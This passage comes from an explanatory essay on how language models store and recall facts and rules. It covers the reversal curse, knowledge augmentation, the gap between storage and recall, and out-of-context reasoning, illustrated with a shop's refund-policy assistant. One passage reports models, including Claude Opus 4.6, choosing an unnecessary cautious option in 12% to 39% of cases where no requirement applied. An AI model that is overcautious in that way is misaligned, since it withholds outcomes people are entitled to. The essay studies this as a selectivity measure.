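Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on cue dependence. It used invented biographies of 100,000 people, each giving the person's name followed by six facts. After reverse training, the model could supply the full name 99% of the time from all six facts and 88% of the time from three, but 0% of the time from the birth date alone. In the reversed text the name came after all the other facts, so the model had learned to produce it from the facts together rather than from the birth date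 alone.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried adding sentences that carry no information. An identity bridge is a statement such as "The name of Alice is Alice". It is surprising that this could help, but a small example shows how it might. Write the weights as a table whose rows are the inputs Alice and Bob and whose columns are the outputs Alice and Bob. The identity sentences ask for a 1 in both diagonal cells, and the fact "Alice's husband is Bob" asks for a 1 in the cell from Alice to Bob. The cell from Bob to Alice is free:

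$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Among all weights that fit the training data, gradient descent in models of this kind tends towards those with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is lower for simple, repetitive structure. This table's norm is about 2.24 when $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x = 1$, so the table with the smallest norm also contains the reverse fact. Without the identity sentences, the training data doesn't fix the diagonal cells either, and the table with the smallest norm has a zero in every cell except the one from Alice to Bob.

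The example leaves out the words for the relations. Ma and colleagues' proof for a one-layer transformer includes them and assumes that the embeddings for "husband" and "wife" point in exactly opposite directions, so they already encode that one relation is the reverse of the other.

They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. When trained on facts in one direction only, it scored about 0% on the reverse. With their method it reached about 50%, and results were similar for parents and children. Adding the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The method worked with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with six copies of each fact phrased in terms of "the name of Alice's husband". The model also learned to copy the name it was given, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% for one-token names but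 10% for three-token names, so the method would work poorly on anything as long as a refund policy.

### Cures that change what the model predicts

Researchers can also train a model to fill gaps instead of altering the text, which lets it use the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared gap filling with next-token prediction in two models from the GLM family, which supports both. After fine-tuning on name-first facts about the invented celebrities, both models scored 0% at naming the person from the description if they had learned by next-token prediction, but 88% and 74% if they had learned by filling gaps. The models and facts were the same, so the training objective must matter.

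Lv and colleagues then adapted the method to Llama models, in which each token normally attends only to earlier ones. During fine-tuning, they let tokens attend to later ones too, hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to restore them. They used ordinary next-token training on half of the steps. Accuracy on the reverse questions rose from 0% to 68% for the model with 7 billion weights and to 72% for the one with 13 billion. The method helped less in other tests. When the training sentences put the description first, the correct answer became more probable, but the model hardly ever produced it. On school mathematics problems rewritten to run backwards from the answer, accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

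Masked diffusion models go further, since they learn only by filling gaps and write by starting from a text that is all gaps. From a statement such as "Power is Knowledge", the model learns to restore "Power" when it sees only "is Knowledge". That doesn't yet answer the reverse question, in which "Knowledge" comes first and the gap last. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains the transfer by splitting what one word contributes to the score of another into two factors. In a one-layer model, the contribution of $B$ at position $j$ to the score of $A$ in a gap at position $i$ is

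$$\alpha_{i,j} \, Y_{A,B}$$

The term $Y_{A,B}$ stores how strongly $B$ predicts $A$, and it is the same wherever the two words appear. The term $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from the gap to $B$, which depends on their positions. Training on the original order increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can use it to answer the reverse question if the gap still attends to $B$.

The researchers tested this by training small models on pairs in one order only. The diffusion models restored the right token in the reverse order in 34% to 56% of cases, depending on sequence length, while a next-token model of similar size scored 0%. As the theory predicts, accuracy also depended on how the model encodes position. On sequences of ten tokens, it was 12% with a method that mixes position into the stored content and nearly 100% with one that lets position affect attention only by adding a constant. In LLaDA,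 a large diffusion model, fine-tuning on facts in one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer to reverse questions, but it stayed below the probability for direct questions. The theory doesn't cover how a model learns that two relations are inverses, or when it might wrongly reverse a statement that holds in only one direction.

### One fact or two entries?

These fixes could work in two ways. Training might produce a single fact that the model can retrieve in either direction, or it might store the same fact a second time as a separate entry. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence of each in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They compared gap-filling in BERT, an older model that attends in both directions, with gap-filling in a version of Google's Gemma that reads a copy of the text with gaps before predicting the full text. They also trained small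 models from scratch.

In "A is B", they call A the source and B the target. They first trained the models without ever hiding the source, keeping everything else the same, so the models never had to predict it from the rest of the text. Reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities fell from 86% for BERT and 45% for Gemma to 0% for both, and it also fell to 0% on two other datasets. So a model has to be trained to predict the source in order to learn the reverse direction.

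The identity bridge complicates this a little, because the model got about half of the reverse questions right without ever practising going from Bob to Alice. The bridge sentences do make Alice a prediction target, but always after a cue that already contains her name. The model may therefore need to practise predicting the source, even if it doesn't need training on the reverse question itself, at least for short names.

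Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined models that could reverse facts. They recorded a model's internal state just before it supplied the missing entity, for a fact and for its reverse, and measured the distance between the two states. The states were far apart, though they should have been close if the model stored both directions as one fact. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell, from the difference between two states, whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. For Gemma, it did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. For BERT, it mainly failed when the other fact was about the same source. Both results suggest that the models store the two directions separately.

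The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the models might link the two directions in some more complicated way. When the researchers asked a false question, with the target in the source's place, the models never gave the source as the answer, so they had not merely associated the two names. They had learned to tell the true reverse from the false version, which is what a user would want, even if they stored the reverse separately.

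In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to restore the source and the relation but never the target, which was visible at every step. Surprisingly, when the model was then asked to complete the same statement in its original order, it got the target right 0% of the time, so using a word to make predictions had not taught the model to produce that word.

### A second cue for a rule

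The evidence above is almost all about facts, with a little on mathematics and translation, so applying it to rules is an inference. Suppose the shop's developer fine-tunes the model on sample conversations and, as many developers do, computes the loss only on the assistant's replies. The model then sees the customers' messages as input but is never trained to predict them. If the result about never-predicted words carries over to rules, the assistant could learn to offer store credit after a late refund request and still be unable to say when it does so. That would be consistent with the models described earlier that could not name the conditions of their own behaviour.

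If rules behave like facts, training documents that state the rule in the other order would let the assistant name the condition, but only by giving it a second cue. Such a cue can be narrow. In the biographies, a model that could find a name from three facts could not find it from a birth date. Editing a model's weights directly has the same limit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between information a model could use in the reverse direction and information it actually retrieves when asked the reverse question. The paper proposes installing cues from both sides of the same statement.

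The customer with the faulty boots supplies neither cue. In the hand-worked example, a lesson carries over to a new input in proportion to how closely that input resembles the training input. A large model computes its representation from the whole message, so its representations of "I want my money back" and "I'd like a refund" may well be similar. Reversal is an extreme case, in which the new cue shares almost nothing with the old one. A rule will therefore probably fail less badly when a customer merely rephrases a request than the reversal curse suggests. The reversal curse also doesn't show how quickly recall declines as messages become less like the training text.

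A more thorough fix would give the model one representation of the rule's condition that every suitable message activates. Wang and Sun's design does this for entities, which have names. But "a customer asking for a refund after 30 days" describes an open-ended class of situations, and no existing module is designed to map them all to one vector. A developer who trains a rule in both orders should therefore test it with messages that match neither trained wording, because the model could succeed on those two wordings by storing the rule as two separate entries.

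## How much of what a model has stored can it recall?

Experiments on facts suggest that a handful of varied texts can give a model many more cues for recalling a fact than one per text, because they change what the model connects the fact to. A developer may therefore not have to write training text for every way a customer might complain.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. In the simplest version, each person had one six-sentence biography that gave these facts in a fixed order and named the person only once, at the start. The researchers trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, so the models had no other source for the facts. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people,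 such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half.

The models had memorized the biographies. Given the text up to a fact, they predicted the first token of the fact more than 99% of the time. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. They did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but got only 33% of those right. The question format doesn't explain the failures, since the models could learn to answer questions about the first half almost perfectly. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times also failed.

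Allen-Zhu and Li then wrote five biographies for each person, with different sentences in a shuffled order, and kept the model and training settings the same. Accuracy rose to 96.6%. Rewording alone gave 41%, and shuffling alone gave 70%. They call training on many rewordings and reorderings of the same content "knowledge augmentation".

To find out why it works, they used probes, simple classifiers for reading a piece of information from a model's internal state, at the points in a biography just before each fact. In the models that had seen one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at every point until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. These models could produce the employer only after reading the rest of the biography. They had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied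 communications at MIT, works at Meta". A question gives only the person's name, which was not enough for these models to recall the employer.

In the models that had seen five varied biographies, the probes were almost always right at the first point, before the text had mentioned any of the facts. When the order of the facts keeps changing, only the name reliably comes before every fact, so the model does best by connecting each fact to the name. In a further test, the models read only a name. The probes' accuracy in reading off the facts then closely tracked the models' accuracy in answering questions.

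The benefit also spread to people whose biographies had not changed. Adding 100,000 more people with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on the people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text of a different kind did not help. In the reversal experiments, by contrast, training on 30 facts in both orders did not help with the others. Those experiments used far fewer examples, and a model may need many before it learns a general way of storing facts.

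Another method was to mix questions about half the people into the training text from the start. Models trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Gap filling, which had helped with reversal, mostly failed here even with varied text. For a fact like "Bellevue, WA", the model learned to predict each word from its neighbour instead of from the person's name.

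If rules behave like these facts, a model may link a rule that appears once in a long specification to the paragraphs around it. The shop's assistant could then recite the refund clause after reading the shipping clause but fail to recall it when given a complaint about boots. Varied documents should help, but it is less clear what the model would link the rule to, because a late refund request has no fixed label like the name that comes up in every question about a person.

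### What today's large models store

The biography models had at most 682 million weights and were trained almost entirely on biographies. Large commercial models are trained on much of the internet, where many facts appear in several wordings and orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gap between storage and recall remains in 13 models, from Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

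They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training text. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money. The article names the band first, so here the direct question is "Who was the bassist?" and the reverse question is "Which band?"

Since outsiders can't inspect the weights of most of these models, the researchers defined storage and recall by behaviour. To test encoding, they gave the model the article's own text up to the missing name. In one task the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question placed at the end of it. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the article: two direct and two reverse, each in one wording close to the article and one more conversational wording. The model answered every question eight times, and its grade $g(q)$ was the share of gradable answers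 that were correct. Then

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > \tfrac12 \text{ for at least one of the 2 encoding tasks}$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > \tfrac12 \text{ for all 4 questions}$$

The models took the encoding tests without thinking (writing out reasoning before the answer), so that they could not work out a fact they had not stored. They took the knowledge tests both with and without thinking. The results sort facts into five profiles. An encoding failure is a fact that the model neither encodes nor knows. A recall failure is one that it encodes but does not know even with thinking. In direct recall, the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking. In recall with thinking, it encodes the fact but knows it only after thinking. The rarest profile is inference without encoding, in which the model fails the encoding tests but answers the knowledge tests correctly after thinking.

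| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

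The strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having stored them. Making a model larger mainly improved storage. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, the share of facts it failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, but the share it stored and failed to recall rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had more stored facts to recall.

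The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in one of two tries, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 92% chance of passing each question, it would know only 72% of the facts. So "fails to recall a quarter of what it stores" means that for about a quarter of those facts, the model gets at least one of four reasonable questions wrong most of the time, not that the facts are out of reach.

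Still, the contrast between the two kinds of test is good evidence that recall depends on the cue. The same model can usually supply a fact when prompted with the article's own words, and less often when given only a question. The article also narrows down the possible answers, so some successes on the encoding tests may be informed guesses. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding facts that the preceding text made easy to guess.

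### Popularity and direction

Recall depended strongly on how well known a fact was. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The other leading models showed the same pattern. These models had stored most of the obscure facts they got wrong, although earlier researchers had often assumed that such mistakes happened because the model had never stored the fact.

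Page views count readers, so they only roughly measure how often a fact appeared in the training data. But popular subjects probably appear in more wordings and orders, which would make them the counterpart in ordinary training data of the people with five biographies. By analogy, the shop's assistant would recall the rules that appear in hundreds of training documents but struggle to recall the clause that appears in two.

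All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. The gap was much smaller than in the original reversal experiments, probably because many Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere in the opposite order.

GPT-5 passed the questions in both directions for about 65% of its encoded facts. If success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other, the expected share would be 0.829 × 0.74, or about 61%. Success in one direction is therefore a surprisingly weak predictor of success in the other, as one would expect if models often store the two directions separately.

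In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but cannot always produce it. Lin and colleagues' account of the reversal curse suggests a more cautious reading, in which the model starts from each band named in the options and so answers several direct questions instead of a reverse one.

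Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the same advantage for recognition during training. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, with ten paraphrased sentences for each, and tested them after every pass through the data. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the answer. At some stages their judgments were well above chance, but they could produce almost none of the answers. The training loss fell steadily throughout, with no change that would reveal the gap.

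When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. They also trained models on versions of the facts with new answers. These models stopped giving the old answers but, when asked, still confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. None of the new training sentences had stated that the old answers were wrong.

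This gives the shop a reason not to test a rule by asking the assistant to confirm it. An assistant might agree that late refunds become store credit long before it could state the rule unprompted. Suppose the shop also extends its refund window from 30 days to 60 and trains the assistant on the new policy. If rules behave like these facts, the assistant would state the new limit but might still agree with a customer who insisted it was 30 days.

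### What thinking recovers

The models did much better when they could think before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that, with thinking, the Gemini and GPT-5 models, which were trained to reason at length, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Since the questions needed no chain of deductions, the researchers believe that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored, probably because the reasoning text supplies further cues.

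Thinking helped most on the kinds of questions where recall without it was lowest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap from 21 points to about 12.

A model that varies its guesses over several attempts will sometimes be right by luck, which could also produce gains like these. The researchers checked this by counting how often a model answered correctly in nearly all of eight tries. In the models trained to reason, thinking raised that share too, which luck would not do. The Gemma models reasoned only because the prompt told them to, and thinking made them more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently. The two groups also differ in size and in many other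 aspects of their training, so it isn't certain that training to reason explains the difference.

Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts. Thinking also takes computation, and a model could use it selectively only if it could detect when its first answer was unreliable.

### Rewording the question made no measurable difference

If recall required the input to resemble the training text, rewording a question should make recall worse. Calderon and colleagues tested this using two versions of each question, one that reused the article's phrases and one phrased as a person might ask it. In the conversational version of the Love and Money question, for example, the "three former members" became "three guys". The researchers compared success rates on the two versions for 13 models, with and without thinking, on direct and reverse questions, in open and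 multiple-choice form. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons.

This result deserves as much weight as the effects of popularity and direction, because it comes from the same facts and the same models. It rules out large effects of wording, but could it hide small ones? A rough calculation treats the two versions as independent samples of 2,150 facts with success rates near 80%. The standard error of the difference is then

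$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{2150}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

With the correction for 104 tests, a lone significant result must be about 3.9 standard errors from zero, or roughly 5 points. The tests could therefore have missed a wording effect of 2 or 3 points, but they should have detected one as large as GPT-5's 9-point direction gap. They also compared overall success rates, which would not change if rewording helped with some facts and hurt equally with others.

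The claim that recall needs inputs that resemble training is therefore too broad, at least for facts in large models. Calderon and colleagues describe recall as tied to the contexts, phrasings and orderings in which a fact appeared in training, but their tests support this for ordering and not for phrasing. The effect of popularity doesn't fit the claim neatly either, since a question about an obscure band can match that band's article as closely as a question about a famous band matches its article. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that recall depends on whether the cue contains the part of the fact that the model learned to start from, and on how often and in how many forms the training text presented the fact. Once those conditions hold, the words around the cue matter little.

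The narrower claim also explains the biography results. Rewording the training text made a large difference there by changing what the model connected each fact to. Once the model had connected the facts to names, it could answer questions that looked nothing like a biography.

Larger changes in wording can matter. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) probed ten open models for an internal difference between true and false statements. The probes separated the two well in ordinary English, but did steadily worse as the researchers added typos, inverted the word order or translated the statements into French and Spanish. These changes go further than a conversational rephrasing, and the study measured whether probes could separate true from false statements, not whether models could recall facts. It therefore doesn't contradict the null result, but it is a reason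 not to assume that the result holds for a customer who writes in broken English or another language.

Wording also matters when a claim in the prompt conflicts with what the model has stored. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, across 31 models, the phrasing of the question strongly affected whether a model favoured the stored answer or the one in the prompt, and that modern models were more sensitive to phrasing than old ones such as GPT-2. A shop's assistant will face this conflict whenever a customer writes that the website promises refunds for 60 days and the assistant has stored a different period.

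The null result has a more important limit when we apply it to rules. Both versions of a question kept the names of the band and its members, and a name is the cue that matters most. The equivalent for the refund rule would be two messages that both contain "refund" and "45 days". The message about the Easter boots replaces the words that identify the rule, so the phrasing tests don't show that a model would recall the rule when it reads that message.

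### Nobody asks for a rule

Moving from facts to rules changes more than the wording of the input. A question like "Who was the bassist?" makes clear that the model needs a stored fact, and that the fact is a person's name. The customer with the boots wants money back and doesn't ask what the policy is, so the assistant has to recall the policy without a cue to look for one. Recall rates for facts are measured by asking questions, so the rates for rules could be much lower.

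The gap between what a model has stored and what it recalls can be large even for common sense. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Any of these models could explain what a car wash does if asked. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 142 problems in which an obvious consideration favours a choice that an unstated requirement rules out. The models averaged 84% accuracy overall, but 61.5% on problems like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on these.

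Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as they weakened the misleading consideration. In seven open models, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the preference for walking over driving. The preference fell with distance almost identically whether the goal was to wash the car or to buy coffee. If the models had treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would not have affected the car-wash answer. The requirement raised the preference for driving by a roughly constant amount, which a short distance could outweigh. The salience problem that affects rules in a long prompt thus seems to affect unstated knowledge too, since one prominent detail in the input can outweigh it.

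Models also made the opposite mistake. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of problems that differed by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, so that the requirement applied in one version only. Ten models chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of cases where they did not need to, compared with about 10% for human raters. If $p_A$ is the share of cautious choices when the requirement applies and $p_R$ the share when it doesn't, a model's selectivity is

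$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but its selectivity was only 0.82 because it was also cautious in 18% of the other cases. Similarly, an assistant that offered store credit to everyone would pass every test with late refund requests. The developer also has to send it requests from customers who still qualify for a refund to show that it is using the rule.

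The step at which the models fail is harder to establish. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, added a sentence stating the requirement to similar problems. This raised accuracy by 2 to 29 points across 14 models compared with a neutral sentence of the same length, so most of the models had not been making full use of the requirement on their own. In two open models, probes of the internal state could detect whether the requirement applied with 94.5% and 88% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models hold the information but do not always use it when choosing an answer.

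That conclusion would mean that the models fail after recalling the requirement. But a probe that distinguishes two versions of a problem may be detecting only the words that differ between them, not whether the model has connected those words with the requirement. The researchers also copied the internal state from the version that stated the requirement into a run on the version that did not. This moved one model strongly towards the right answer and had almost no effect on the other, so the two models may well fail for different reasons.

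These requirements are common sense, and no developer trained the models to follow them as rules. A model could recall the refund rule more reliably. Fine-tuning on sample conversations gives the model practice in responding to complaints that never mention a policy, which an article about a Scottish band does not. The developer can also choose how often the rule appears and in how many forms, so it need not be as obscure as a fact from a rarely visited page. Training only on documents that describe the rule would still vary its wording, but the model wouldn't get practice applying it.

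## Can a model act on a rule it has only read about?

Suppose the shop's developer fine-tunes the assistant on articles saying that the assistant offers store credit for late refunds, but not on any conversations in which it does so. When a customer writes in, the input contains neither the rule nor an example of anyone following it. Researchers call it "out-of-context reasoning" when a model uses information from training that is absent from the current input.

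Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives an example with facts. A model that has to answer immediately can name Camilo José Cela as the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The year, 1989, is not in the input, so the model has presumably combined two stored facts. Acting on a described rule is different, because the model has to turn a stored sentence into behaviour.

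### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of whether a model can act on a rule it has only read about. In *Taken out of context*, they invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German". The training text contained no examples of these seven chatbots doing their tasks. The researchers then gave the model a prompt such as "Pangolin is given the input 'What's the weather like?'", let it continue as Pangolin, and counted a reply in German as correct.

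After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model scored at most 6% on average across the seven chatbots, against 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings of each description, written by ChatGPT, accuracy rose to 17%. They then added three more chatbots, with both descriptions and 50 sample replies each, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. Accuracy on the original seven rose to about 37%. With the sample replies but without the rewordings, the model did no better than before fine-tuning. These results match the biography experiments, in which varied wording made stored facts usable.

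The average hides large differences between the tasks. These are the scores of the largest GPT-3 after training on both the rewordings and the sample replies:

| Chatbot | Behaviour described in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's international calling code | 60% |
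| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Pangolin | Replies in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's task only requires the model to repeat a sentence it has memorized. A model that did this task perfectly and failed all the others would average 14%, so the 17% from rewordings alone may reflect little rule-following. The Raccoon and Aardvark results are better evidence, but their inputs were bare adjectives or country names, which hint at the kind of answer wanted. A question about the weather doesn't suggest that the answer should be in German. This difference could explain why the model did well on some tasks and failed on others, although the experiment did not test it.

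Accuracy also depended on the prompt, ranging from 5% to 42% across seven prompts after the same training. The best prompt used the format of the sample replies. Adding a worked example of another chatbot to two of the prompts made the results worse. For facts, rewording the question conversationally had made no measurable difference, but these prompts differed much more from one another, and the model had to perform a task rather than just name an answer.

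Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could recite the descriptions in response to new questions. The smallest models learned to do this about as well as the largest. Acting on the descriptions was harder and improved with size. So the models had encoded the rules and could recall them when asked, but often did not use them when the situation called for it. Models of every size also did better with the description in the prompt, and for GPT-3 that advantage grew between the versions with 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights.

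### Two facts learned in separate documents

In all these tests, the prompt and every description named the chatbot. In a harder version, the prompt instead used a phrase like "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". Some training documents said that this assistant was Pangolin and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none said both. The best model averaged 9%. Most of the success came from the German task, which GPT-3 models performed on more than half of inputs with one particular prompt. Without that task, most prompts gave scores near zero.

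GPT-3 is weak by current standards, and Evans notes that recent models are much better at combining several facts without writing out the steps. But newer models have still failed to do this with facts learned in fine-tuning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models answered questions about each fact almost perfectly. They also did well on "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" if they could write out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they scored no better than chance, even though the training data included 450 worked examples of such combinations about other people.

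One possible cause is that a transformer processes text layer by layer, so it can combine two facts in a single pass only if it stores the first in an earlier layer than the second. But if facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been near 50%, whereas it was at chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained different layers on different facts to force the right order, and this did not help.

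The models did succeed when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, after fine-tuning on "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

The boots message resembles the favourable case. The refund rule comes from fine-tuning, but the date of Easter and the meaning of "money back" come from pretraining. A shop's own definitions are riskier. Suppose one document says that loyalty members have 60 days to return an order, and another says that anyone with ten past orders is a loyalty member. To answer a customer who has twelve orders but doesn't mention membership, the model would have to combine two rules it learned separately. If rules behave like Balesni and colleagues' facts, an assistant that answers without reasoning will probably apply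 the 30-day limit. Stating both rules in the same document should reduce the risk.

### From examples back to the description

So far the model has gone from a description to the behaviour. It can also go from the behaviour to the description, which is a form of abduction (inferring the explanation that best fits what one observes). In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. One was Pangolin, another was a version of Albatross that only says "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and the third was Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Again, the training text contained descriptions but no examples.

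They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies matched the behavior of one of the chatbots, and asked for its name and how it behaves. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. This matters for cue dependence because the German replies contained neither the name nor a description of the rule. They were an example of the rule being followed, just as the boots message is an example of a late refund request.

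The result was limited. GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it saw any replies, so the replies only strengthened a guess it already favoured. It mostly failed to give the right name for Albatross and Axolotl, and it called itself Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini failed on all three. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but they could describe it from the replies in front of them.

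In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on examples of Axolotl's behaviour in seven rounds, each with a higher share of words that began with a vowel. A GPT-4o model that had first read the descriptions reached an average of 50% such words after four rounds, while one that had not read them needed all seven. Reading the descriptions made no difference for GPT-4o mini.

Berglund and colleagues had seen a stronger effect when they trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a large hidden reward for answering in German. Models trained on text saying that Pangolin speaks German answered in German 88% of the time after 500 reinforcement learning steps, while models without that training never found the reward. Reading about a rule can make it much easier to learn from practice, even when a model that has only read about the rule rarely or never follows it. For the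 shop, this favours training on documents first and then on a modest number of sample conversations.

### Drawing the inferences before training

Lampinen and colleagues, who showed that Gemini 1.5 Flash handles reversals far better when the facts are in its prompt, also tested other kinds of inference. In one dataset, each of 69 training texts stated two premises about nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to choose the conclusion, in this case "All troff are yomp", from six statements. It scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning on the texts and much better with the texts in its prompt. The prompt's advantage was smaller on reversals of simple comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The researchers suspect that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use, because replacing the invented celebrities' names in the reversal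 test with nonsense also lowered the scores a good deal.

Their remedy uses the model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to produce better training text. It works in two ways:

- In the local version, a model reads one sentence at a time and writes rewordings and reversals of it. From "trillips are taller than zax" it should produce "zax are shorter than trillips".
- In the global version, a model reads the whole training set together with one document from it, and writes out everything that follows from that document in combination with the others.

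The developer then fine-tunes on the original text plus these inferences. This adds no new information, but the model now trains on conclusions that were only implicit before. With the inferences added, fine-tuning did about as well as the prompt on reverse questions about the invented celebrities. It did better than the prompt on the nonsense syllogisms and in many of the tests on 110 invented categories. In the category tests, the inferences improved even the answers to reworded versions of trained statements.

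The gains were small for categories when the training text said only which larger category they belonged to, and the prompt did not help much there either. The tests checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, without requiring it to produce the answer itself, so high scores might not carry over to open questions, let alone to behaviour. All the main results come from one model.

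A small experiment on the invented mathematical procedure comes closest to testing the use of rules. In each training answer, before the procedure was applied, the researchers added a sentence identifying the case, such as "This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function". With eight training examples, this improved the results, but putting the same sentence after the answer did not. This suggests the benefit came from the model classifying the case before acting, which it would also have to do to recognize when an internalized rule applies. The added sentences did not help when a model wrote them, though the researchers had not refined the prompt for writing them.

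In the shop, a model with all the policies in its prompt could write thousands of their consequences, such as "A customer who asks in June for their money back on Easter boots gets store credit." Training the assistant on these would shift much of the work of recognizing a late refund request from the live conversation to data preparation. But the training would help only with requests that the examples cover or that the assistant can generalize to from them.

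### Fine-tuning as a constant push

Why does fine-tuning sometimes generalize so well without any reasoning in the input? Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a surprisingly simple answer for several tasks. They used LoRA, a common and cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The model represents each token at each layer by a long list of numbers, its activations $h$. The add-on computes a correction $r(h)$, which could in principle be different for every input. Instead it was nearly always a multiple of the same vector $v$:

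$$h' = h + r(h), \qquad r(h) \approx c\,v$$

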